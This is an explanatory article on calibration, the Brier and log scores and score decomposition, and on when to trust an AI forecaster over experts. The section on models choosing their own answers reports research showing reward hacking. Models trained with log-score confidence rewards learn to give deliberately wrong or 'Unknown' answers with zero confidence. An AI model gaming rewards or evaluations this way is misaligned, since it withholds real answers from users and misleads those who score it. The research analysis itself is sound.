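# Scoring rules and calibration as grounds for trusting an AI system over experts

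## Calibrated probabilities, expert opinion and deference

An AI system can attach a probability to its claims, such as a 70% chance of rain or a 95% chance that its answer to an exam question is right. A single outcome cannot show whether the probability was a good one, since a 70% chance of rain is compatible with a dry day. But anyone can compare many of these probabilities with what happened, as meteorologists have long done with their own forecasts. The resulting track record is one of the few grounds a non-specialist has for relying on a system whose workings they cannot follow.

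Deciding whom to trust is hard when an AI system and experts disagree. Suppose a language model (a system trained on text to produce text) assigns an 80% probability to the claim that a quarterback will join a particular American football team before the season. The people who know the sport best give it 30%. Someone with no knowledge of their own has to decide whether to believe 80%, 30% or something in between.

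*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a real disagreement much like this one. A model gave Kirk Cousins's move to Arizona a higher probability than a betting market did, after combining same-day reports that Cousins meant to keep playing, insider coverage that named Arizona, and news that ruled out rival teams. The model did better than the market. But this success was picked for a case study, and at the most extreme margins many of the models' bets lost, though a few large wins made up for the losses.

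Until recently, when human experts and AI systems disagreed, it was usually sensible to side with the experts. In September 2026, Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how that success declines on other kinds of questions.

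### Calibration and how to measure it

A source of probabilities is calibrated if a share p of the claims to which it gives probability p turn out to be true. The table below shows an invented record of 100 claims.

| Stated probability | Claims | Came true | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0 points |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 15 points |
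| 80% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 0 points |

This model is calibrated at 10% and 80%, but its 30% forecasts are too low and its 60% forecasts are too high. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of forecasts that came true on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated source has all its points on the diagonal. Here the 30% point lies above the diagonal and the 60% point lies below it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that when the numbers express a model's confidence in its own answers, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence.

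Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of claims in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{share true}_b - \text{mean stated probability}_b\,\right|$$

where group b holds n_b of the N claims. For the table this comes to 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.05, or five points.

Real models rarely repeat the same few probabilities, so researchers sort the probabilities into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the mean stated probability in each bin with the share of claims that came true. *Calibrate* (2022), a paper on visualising such data, warns that a small change in the number of bins can drastically change the diagram, and that opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. For example, if eight of ten claims rated 61% come true, and five of ten rated 69% do, both groups are 19 points out. But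 a single bin from 60% to 70% would show no error, because the mean stated probability and the share true are both 65%.

Chance also distorts measured calibration. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because the figure always comes from a finite sample. The 15-point gap at 60% in the table could be due to chance, since a source perfectly calibrated at 60% would show a gap at least that wide in about one in four samples of 20 claims. A small group of claims is therefore weak evidence for or against calibration, which is a problem when the group of interest is the handful of claims that experts dispute.

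Calibration also differs from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. It lacks resolution, the extent to which outcome frequencies differ between claims that the source rates differently. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one human volunteer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the most correct answers, 82.7%, with an ECE of 0.086. The volunteer got 70.5% right but had the lowest ECE, 0.053. One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question cannot represent people in general, but the result shows that ranking by accuracy is no substitute for testing calibration.

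Such tests are scarcer than they should be. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They add that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant tends to worsen calibration even when it raises accuracy. Someone who wants to rely on a model's 80% probability estimate will usually have to find a calibration record elsewhere or compile one.

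### Where a model's probability comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did. They told each model to return, along with its answer, a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the answer was correct, and explained that 25 would mean a random guess among the four options. This method works on any model, including those available only through a paid interface. Its weakness is that the number is generated text and may depend partly on how the request is worded.

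Researchers with access to the model's internals can use token probabilities instead. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers score low simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often take the geometric mean. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. Neither figure is obviously the chance that the answer is true, since a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same correct answer.

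*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a hybrid of the two methods. The model starts writing its confidence as "0.", and the researchers read off the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. They treat each digit as the middle of its range, so an 8 counts as 0.85, and take the average weighted by probability. A model that puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 7 would get a confidence of 0.81.

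The remaining method is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. It suits models whose token probabilities are unavailable, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out, though a model can repeat the same mistake consistently. The method seems to work badly for forecasts. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tried it on 100 events from Kalshi, a prediction market, asking each model ten times for a plain yes or no. GPT-5's ECE was 0.071 by this method and 0.020 when it stated a probability. Ten answers can only yield multiples of 10%, but the deeper problem is probably that a forecaster who thinks an event 70% likely will answer "yes" nearly every time, so the share of yeses comes out far above 70%.

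A model's measured calibration can depend heavily on how its probabilities are obtained. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models and four sets of questions, fixed every answer and its stated confidence, and varied only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probability. That probability averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change in text also changed which was better calibrated, the stated confidence or the token probability. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain the probabilities, and a good record with one method does not show that probabilities obtained with another are calibrated.

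### Where an expert's probability comes from

Here "expert" means any human source compared with the model, whether a person, a panel, a published consensus or a market price. A single expert can state a probability, as the volunteer in *Confidence Bench* did. A panel's probability is usually an average, and an average of 30% could come from ten people who all think 30%, or from three who are nearly certain and seven who think the idea absurd. When a panel votes, the share of votes is different from the average probability. If ten radiologists each put the chance of a tumour at 30% and each vote for the likelier verdict, the share voting "tumour" is zero. The same problem arises when a model answers a yes-or-no question repeatedly.

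In a prediction market, a contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, after a small correction for fees. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) describes the price as the traders' collective probability given all the information they hold. That information includes the official forecasts, which traders can read before they bet, plus whatever the traders add. The price therefore reflects more than the traders' own opinions, and when an AI model's probability differs from it, the price may already include anything the model got from public sources.

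The human forecast of 30% in the opening example needs checking as much as the 80% does. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched the rates at which events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

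### Three decisions behind "trusting the model"

A person who knows both numbers might defer to the model, which means adopting its 80% as their own probability. They might defer partially, starting from the experts' 30% and moving some way toward 80%. Or they might just prefer the model to the experts if they have to act on one of the two.

The same evidence can support one of these decisions but not another. Suppose that in many past cases where this model gave about 80% and similar experts gave about 30%, 60% of the claims came true. Adopting 80% would be a mistake, because it is 20 points too high. Preferring the model to the experts would still be right on average, because the experts were 30 points too low. The best policy would have been to move from 30% to 60%, three-fifths of the way to the model's figure. If only 40% of the claims had come true, the experts would have been the better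 single guide, but moving one-fifth of the way towards the model would still have improved on their estimate.

Someone who knows that experts say 30% needs evidence of calibration before adopting the model's 80%. The evidence must show that 80% is still the right probability given the experts' estimate. *Learning from Experts* (2008) credits Lindley (1982) with a definition that includes this requirement, in which an expert is "probability calibrated" if the decision maker adopts the expert's opinion as their own. Calibration in this sense depends on who the decision maker is and what they know, so a reliability diagram alone cannot establish it.

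Preferring the model to the experts requires scoring both on the same questions with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. A badly calibrated model can still score better if the experts are worse. But a better average score does not make the model the better guide for every decision. *Deference Done Better* (2021), a philosophy paper, holds that to defer to someone is to prefer making *any* decision with their opinions instead of one's own. In the example where 60% of the claims came true, a person who should act whenever the probability exceeds 50% does well to use the model's number, but a person who should act only above 70% does better with the experts' number, even though it is further from 60%.

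How far to move toward the model's forecast depends partly on what evidence each side had. One natural rule weights each forecast by the probability that its source is the better judge. If the model's forecast is 80%, the experts' is 30%, and we are 60% confident that the model is the better judge, the rule gives 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. The rule is sound only if neither side has evidence that the other lacks. If the model had access to this morning's news and the experts gave their number last week, a larger move toward the model may be justified. Averaging is also a problem when one forecast is based partly on the other. Yang and colleagues included current market prices in their models' prompts, so a forecast of 80% made that way already reflects the market's 30%, and averaging the two would count the price twice.

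Philosophers have a similar dispute about reasons rather than numbers. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that a reliable AI's output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for this view is that if the system has a better track record than the user, mixing in the user's judgement can only lower its accuracy. Lange objects that such systems are opaque, and that users will tend to assume the system has already weighed whatever they know. Lange would have users treat the output as one weighty reason among others and defer by default, but withhold or revisit that deference in four situations: the claim lies outside the system's tested domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, the user has evidence it plausibly missed, or a comparably reliable authority disagrees. In the last situation, which is the case of 80% against 30%, users can no longer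 rely on the default, although this is where they most want guidance and they still need a probability.

### The disagreement set

The claims that matter for all three decisions are those on which the model's probability differs from the experts' by more than a threshold, say 20 percentage points. These claims form the disagreement set. The threshold is fixed in advance because someone who had seen the outcomes could choose one that made either side look better.

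Overall figures combine this set with everything else. In the full evaluation by Yang and colleagues, which covered 1,367 Kalshi events, GPT-5 was better calibrated than the market prices, with an ECE of 0.042 compared with 0.069. But the models' forecasts mostly stayed close to the prices they had been shown, and claims on which the two sources nearly agree can dominate an average.

In the 80% row of the table, 32 of the 40 claims came true, as they should if the system is calibrated. Suppose the experts also gave about 80% to thirty of those claims but gave 30% to the other ten. The table doesn't record how many of those ten came true, so it doesn't show whether the system's calibration over all claims carries over to the ones on which it and the experts disagree.

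Yang and colleagues ran into the same question in a proof about betting returns. They wanted to show that a calibrated forecaster whose disagreements with the market lean equally in both directions would expect the same return from betting "yes" as from betting "no". For that they needed the outcome o to depend on the forecast p alone, so that the market price q adds nothing for anyone who already has the forecast:

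$$\mathbb{E}[o \mid p, q] = \mathbb{E}[o \mid p]$$

They did not derive this from calibration. They added it as a further assumption.

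## What the Brier and log scores reward

To find out whether a model or a group of experts is the better guide, someone has to grade both on the same claims with a proper scoring rule. Researchers mostly use the Brier score or the log score. Each compares a stated probability p with the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier}(p,o) = (p-o)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log}(p,o) = -\left[\,o\ln p + (1-o)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

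The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all claims, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 (Brier) or 0.22 (log) if the claim is true, and 0.64 or 1.61 if it is false. Someone who knows nothing can answer 50% to every claim and score 0.25 or 0.69, so a forecaster with a worse score would have done better by doing the same.

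### Why an honest probability scores best

Some reasonable-looking penalties, such as the absolute error (the distance between p and o), are not proper. A forecaster who believes a claim is 60% likely and states p expects an error of 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p. This is smallest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty instead of reporting 60%.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of someone drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball comes out. Absurdly giving every colour a probability of zero lowers the error to 1.

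Squaring the error removes this incentive. If the forecaster believes the claim has probability r, the expected Brier score for stating p is

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = (p-r)^2 + r(1-r)$$

The term r(1 − r) does not depend on p, and the square is zero only when p = r, so the honest report is the unique best one. For the log score, the slope of the expected score gives the same answer:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[-r\ln p-(1-r)\ln(1-p)\right] = \frac{p-r}{p(1-p)}$$

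The expected score falls as p rises toward r and increases once p passes r, so it is lowest at p = r. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest report is the only one that gives the best expected score.

The same algebra gives the cost of being wrong about the probability. Let r now be the true probability, and subtract the expected score for stating r from the expected score for stating p. What remains is the avoidable part of the loss:

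$$\text{Brier: } (p-r)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log: } r\ln\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}$$

The log expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. The two formulas can rank the same errors in opposite orders:

| Stated probability | True probability | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.105 |
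| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.008 | 0.144 |

The Brier score penalizes stating 80% when the truth is 60% about five times as heavily as stating 99% when the truth is 90%, but the log score penalizes it less heavily. The Brier penalty depends only on the distance between the stated and true probabilities, which is 20 points in the first case and 9 in the second. The log penalty depends on ratios. Someone who relies on the 80% forecast will see twice as many failures as expected, and someone who relies on the 99% forecast will see ten times as many. A model can therefore score better than an expert under one rule and worse under the other.

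The log score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence near the extremes. Stating 90% when the true probability is 99% adds 0.071 to the expected penalty, about half as much as stating 99% when the true probability is 90%. Under the Brier score, either error adds 0.008.

### Extreme probabilities and clipping

The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives a false claim a probability of 99% gets a log score of 4.6, which rises to 6.9 at 99.9% and 13.8 at 99.9999%. At 100% the score is infinite, and a single such forecast makes the forecaster's average infinite, however good the rest are. The justification for this severe penalty is that a person who takes "100%" literally has no reason to guard against error.

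The log score's severe penalties are harder to defend when some outcomes are recorded incorrectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that if many true probabilities lie near 0 or 1, a single mislabelled outcome can dominate the log score. In the paper's example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. If 5% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, the forecaster's expected log score is 0.550, which it could improve to 0.545 by never going below about 9% or above about 91%. The log score is still proper here, but it rewards predicting the recorded outcome, which sometimes differs from what happened.

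Researchers usually avoid infinite scores by limiting how extreme a probability can be. One method puts a floor under the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, a method for training a model to forecast, point out that a log score with such a floor is no longer proper. Suppose the floor is 0.001 and a forecaster believes a claim is 99.8% likely. Stating 99.8% gives an expected loss of 0.0144, while stating 100% gives 0.0138, because the loss is zero if the claim is true and the floor caps it at 6.9 if the claim is false.

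The alternative is to clip the report itself, so that 100% counts as 99.9% whether the claim turns out true or false. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the best report under this method is the true probability, clipped to the same range, so exaggerating gains nothing. But the score can no longer distinguish 99.9% from 99.9999%, a difference that matters when the claim is that some rare disaster won't happen. The Brier score needs no clipping, but a published log score is hard to interpret unless the clipping limits are given too.

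### Scores as averages over decisions

If both rules are proper but rank forecasters differently, a user needs a reason to prefer one. Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) provides a reason by showing that a proper score is a weighted average of the losses a person would suffer by using the forecasts to make many different yes-or-no decisions.

Levinstein explains the result with an umbrella example. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day makes Alice 2 units worse off than leaving it at home, and being caught in the rain without it makes her 3 units worse off than having it. If the probability of rain is p, her expected loss is 3p if she leaves it at home and 2(1 − p) if she carries it. She should carry it when p is above 2/5. Dividing both losses by their total of 5 gives 0.4 for carrying it needlessly and 0.6 for getting wet.

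Any decision of this kind has a threshold θ, the probability above which a person should act. After the same rescaling, the loss is θ for acting on a false claim, 1 − θ for failing to act on a true one, and zero for a correct decision. For a single threshold, this loss is proper but not strictly proper. Alice takes her umbrella whether the forecast is 45% or 95%, so hearing one when the true probability is the other does not increase her expected loss.

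Someone who doesn't know which decisions the forecasts will serve can average the loss over all thresholds, with a weight m(θ) for how often each threshold arises and how much is at stake there:

$$S(p,1) = \int_p^1 (1-\theta)\,m(\theta)\,d\theta \qquad\qquad S(p,0) = \int_0^p \theta\,m(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here S(p,1) is the score if the claim is true and S(p,0) is the score if it is false. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score has this form. The score is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has positive weight.

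Setting m(θ) = 2 everywhere gives the Brier score, which is (1 − p)² for a true claim and p² for a false one. Setting m(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)) gives the log score. For a true claim, the factor 1 − θ cancels, leaving the integral of 1/θ from p to 1, which is −ln p.

The two rules ranked the errors differently because they weight thresholds differently. Stating 80% instead of 60% leads to a wrong decision only if the threshold lies between 60% and 80%, where the log score's weight rises from about 4 to 6. Stating 99% instead of 90% leads to one only if the threshold lies between 90% and 99%. That range is less than half as wide, but the log score's weight there rises from 11 to 101. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, so it penalizes the first error more because its range is wider.

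The appropriate score depends on what the forecasts are for. Levinstein considers the probability that one's house will burn down this year. The difference between 1% and 0.01% should greatly affect what someone pays for insurance, so a rule that behaves like the log score near zero makes sense. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't change what a homeowner does, and the log score still rewards forecasters for distinguishing them. For rain, most practical thresholds are nearer the middle, so the log score's emphasis on the extremes is unsuitable.

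### When one forecaster is better for every decision

An average over thresholds can hide that a forecaster is worse at some of them. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) presents the Murphy diagram, which plots the loss at each threshold separately. The horizontal axis is the threshold θ, from 0 to 1, and the height of a forecaster's curve at each θ is the average loss of someone who used the forecasts to make decisions with that threshold. The area under the curve is half the Brier score.

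If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster scores at least as well under every proper rule and is at least as good a guide for every decision of this type. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. If the curves cross, each forecaster is better for some decisions, and either can score better overall depending on the weights. To check a real record for dominance, it is enough to compare the curves at, and just below, the probabilities the two forecasters stated.

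In the earlier example, the model gave 80%, the experts gave 30%, and 60% of the claims came true. The model has the better Brier score, 0.28 against 0.33. On the Murphy diagram, the two curves coincide below 30% and above 80%, where both forecasts lead to the same action. The model's curve is lower between 30% and 60%, and the experts' curve is lower between 60% and 80%, which is why the experts were the better guide at a threshold of 70%.

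Dominance may be uncommon. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten artificial forecasters, made to resemble participants in a real forecasting survey, who each gave probabilities for 21 world events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. In the other 42, the ranking depended on which proper score was used. With 21 events, though, chance alone could make many curves cross.

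They also compared professional forecasters' probabilities of a US recession with those of a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had the lower curve at every threshold, and at low thresholds the difference was too large to explain by chance. The professionals could read news from within the quarter, which gave them an advantage.

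Ehm and colleagues cite a proof that if two forecasters both make ideal use of their evidence, and one has all of the other's evidence and more, the better-informed one dominates. An AI system doesn't meet these conditions just because it has read far more than any expert. It would also have to know whatever the experts know from experience or private contact, and real forecasters, human or AI, seldom make ideal use of their evidence.

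### Training a model on different proper scores

Developers also use proper scores as training rewards, and the choice of score can change how the trained model forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, separately with each of five strictly proper rules on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. They tested the resulting models on 965 other questions. For each training question, the model produced eight forecasts, and training raised the probability of those that scored better than the group's average.

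They used the log and Brier scores, as well as the spherical score, another standard rule, which gives extra weight to thresholds near 50%. They defined the other two rules directly by their threshold weights. Beta(2,8) emphasises low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) puts nearly all its weight around 50%.

| Trained with | Brier score | Log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 |
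| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 |
| Untrained model | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 |

Training on each of the five rules improved on the untrained model. Of the test questions, 28.5% resolved "yes", and forecasting that percentage for every question would have produced a Brier score of 0.204. Brier training gave the best Brier score and log training gave the best calibration. The same rule need not lead on both, because a score reflects resolution as well as calibration. Beta(8,8) gives little weight to errors at high and low probabilities, and training on it produced the worst calibration of the five.

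The gap of 0.0005 between the two best Brier scores is too small to justify preferring Brier training. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so another random seed could have changed the order. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three seeds each, log training had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. It also kept its lead in calibration, with an average ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

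The ranking also depended on how the researchers tested the models. The table pools five forecasts per question, but with one forecast per question, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score and ECE. The log scores are also sensitive to single questions. The researchers clipped probabilities at 0.1% and 99.9%, and if all five forecasts on one question had been at the wrong limit, that question alone would have added 0.007 to the average, more than the 0.005 difference between log training and Brier training.

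The evidence for an improvement over the untrained model is much stronger. For both log and Brier training, the 95% interval for the reduction in Brier score runs from about 0.012 to 0.03. But the study covers one model and one collection of news questions, and it used the same training settings for every rule rather than tuning them for each one.

One difference between the two rules did persist across the three seeds: Brier training did more to improve information, and log training did more to reduce noise. Turtel and colleagues estimated this with a statistical model that splits each improvement into reduced bias, better information and less random noise. If the difference holds for other models, log training would suit a user who acts on single forecasts, while a user who averages many forecasts could remove much of the noise anyway.

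A training procedure can also stop a proper score from rewarding honest probabilities. A common version of this kind of training divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Ye and colleagues prove that this can shift the probability that the training favours. If a model's scores vary twice as much when an event happens as when it doesn't, training with large groups pushes a model whose evidence supports 50% towards 33%. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but had little effect on how often the model's top choice was right, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Turtel and colleagues left the division out for the same reason.

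### When the model chooses the claim as well

In forecasting, somebody else sets the claim and the model only supplies a probability. A model that answers open questions chooses its answer and then states how confident it is. It can therefore also improve its score by choosing an answer whose correctness is easy to predict, and the easiest to predict is an answer that is certainly wrong.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

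Replacing the Brier score with the log score breaks the arrangement. The expected reward becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Suppose a model's reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus the log score (using natural logs) of its stated confidence. If its best answer has a 50% chance of being right and it states that confidence, its expected reward is −0.19. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence, it gets 0. The model therefore scores higher on average by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

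In general, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the biggest gap, across all stated confidences p, between the penalty when the answer is right and the penalty when it is wrong. For the Brier score this gap is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite reward is enough.

In Damani and colleagues' own tests, adding the Brier score to a reward for correctness cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on questions that require a model to combine facts from several passages. Accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

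Damani and colleagues proved that the log version could fail but did not show it failing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed this failure in a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B. On a version of the same question set with some passages removed, adding the full log score to a reward for correctness lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 20.2% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 2.0% on hard ones. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but only a few points on another. Some of the trained models had learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

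Tan and colleagues found failures similar to the log score's when they doubled the weight of the Brier score. At that weight, a model can expect a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer is less than 50% likely to be right. When they instead gave the log score about a fifth of its full weight, accuracy stayed close to what the correctness reward alone achieved. The incentive to answer wrongly then remains only for confidences below about 0.5%, and clipping can remove it.

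The same loophole affects evaluation, because a model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence gets perfect Brier and log scores if the grader marks the answer wrong. A ranking based only on scores for models' confidence in their own answers could therefore place a model that declines to answer above one that attempts the questions. A comparison between a model and experts is fair only if neither side chooses the claims it is scored on.

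## Splitting a score into calibration and resolution

A Brier score can be poor for several reasons. The stated probabilities may not match how often the claims come true. They may match, but barely separate the likely claims from the unlikely ones. Or the claims may be hard to predict. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into a separate term for each reason.

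To derive the split, put claims that received the same probability into one group. Group k holds a share w_k of all the claims. The forecaster gave each of them probability p_k, and a share f_k came true. The algebra that showed honest reports to be best also gives the average Brier score within a group, (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (p_k-f_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k f_k(1-f_k)$$

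The first sum is the calibration error, which resembles ECE but squares the gaps. The second is the score that would remain if someone replaced each stated probability with the share that came true. Now let f̄ be the base rate, the share of all claims that came true. The group shares average to f̄, so the second sum equals f̄(1 − f̄) minus the variance of those shares:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

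Uncertainty is the Brier score of someone who states the base rate for every claim. It is the same for all forecasters who face the same claims.

The invented record of 100 claims used earlier to illustrate calibration has a base rate of 51%. Its calibration error is 0.0065, its resolution is 0.0704 and its uncertainty is 0.2499, so its Brier score is 0.186. Correcting the 30% and 60% forecasts would improve the score only to about 0.18.

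Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gets the same terms by subtracting scores. It scores the original forecasts, a recalibrated set that uses the shares f_k, and the base rate used as a forecast. The calibration error is the original score minus the recalibrated score, and the resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated score.

The subtraction works for any score. For the log score it gives

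$$\text{Log} = \sum_k w_k\, D(f_k\,\|\,p_k) - \sum_k w_k\, D(f_k\,\|\,\bar f) + H(\bar f)$$

Here D(r‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra loss from stating p when the true probability is r, and H(f̄) = −f̄ ln f̄ − (1 − f̄) ln(1 − f̄) is the entropy of the base rate. The resolution term is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, which measures how much the forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome on average. Bröcker (2008) proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits into these three terms.

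### Three forecasters

Suppose half the claims in a set have a 90% chance each of being true and the other half have a 10% chance each, so the base rate is 50%. Forecaster A says 50% every time. Forecaster B can tell the two kinds apart and says 90% or 10%. Forecaster C can also tell them apart, but says 99% or 1%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
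|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0981 | 0.470 |

The calibration and resolution columns use the Brier version. A is perfectly calibrated and C is not, but C is far more useful. For any decision with a threshold between 10% and 90%, C's forecasts lead to the same actions as B's.

A is still the better guide for some decisions. Someone who should act only above 95% will act on C's 99% forecasts, although those claims are true only 90% of the time. That person would lose less by listening to A and never acting. If C instead said 99.99% and 0.01%, its Brier score would still be only 0.10, but its log score would be 0.92, which is worse than A's.

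*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes calibrated predictions as ones that a user can accept at face value. Doing so is safe for a user who knows nothing else about the claim. Resolution measures how much such a user learns from the forecasts. A's 50% is safe to adopt, but anyone who knows the base rate learns nothing from it. B's forecasts remove 64% of the uncertainty under the Brier score and 53% under the log score. C's forecasts contain as much information as B's, but a user who takes them at face value will be overconfident.

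Resolution looks smaller when it is measured against a better starting point than the base rate, and few people who consult a model start from the base rate alone. Siegert analysed forecasts of European summer temperatures over 27 years, using a version of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The resolution was 0.079 compared with the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 compared with a forecast based on the previous summer. A user who already has the experts' probabilities can use those instead of the base rate. The resolution term then measures how much better the recalibrated model scores than the experts.

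### Why good calibration is not proof of expertise

Someone who has C's past record can obtain B's score by replacing each 99% with 90% and each 1% with 10%. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that this kind of substitution is the best anyone can do with a forecaster's numbers alone. It improves every strictly proper score unless the forecaster was already calibrated. Nobody can turn A into B this way, because A's record contains nothing that separates the two kinds of claim. Zhu and Ebert likewise write that statistical correction of weather forecasts can always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution.

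High resolution is useful only to someone who knows how to interpret the forecasts. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that a forecaster who gets the sign of every forecast wrong keeps its full resolution, even though its forecasts become very inaccurate. If B gave 10% instead of 90% and 90% instead of 10%, its resolution would still be 0.16, but its Brier score would be 0.73. A user who had B's record could correct the mistake at once, but without it would do much better with A.

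The correction can be made while forecasts are still coming in. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) describes a simple way to do this that requires no knowledge of the subject. Each time the original forecaster states a probability, the procedure replaces it with the share of earlier events given that same probability that actually happened. For C, the corrected forecasts settle near 90% and 10%, and in the long run their Brier score is no worse than C's would be without the calibration error.

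This makes ECE easy to game. A forecaster who knows the base rate can state it every time and get an ECE near zero. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* cites a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows that even a forecaster who doesn't know the base rate can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes. *Calibeating* concludes that a test for expertise should use the Brier score instead of the calibration score.

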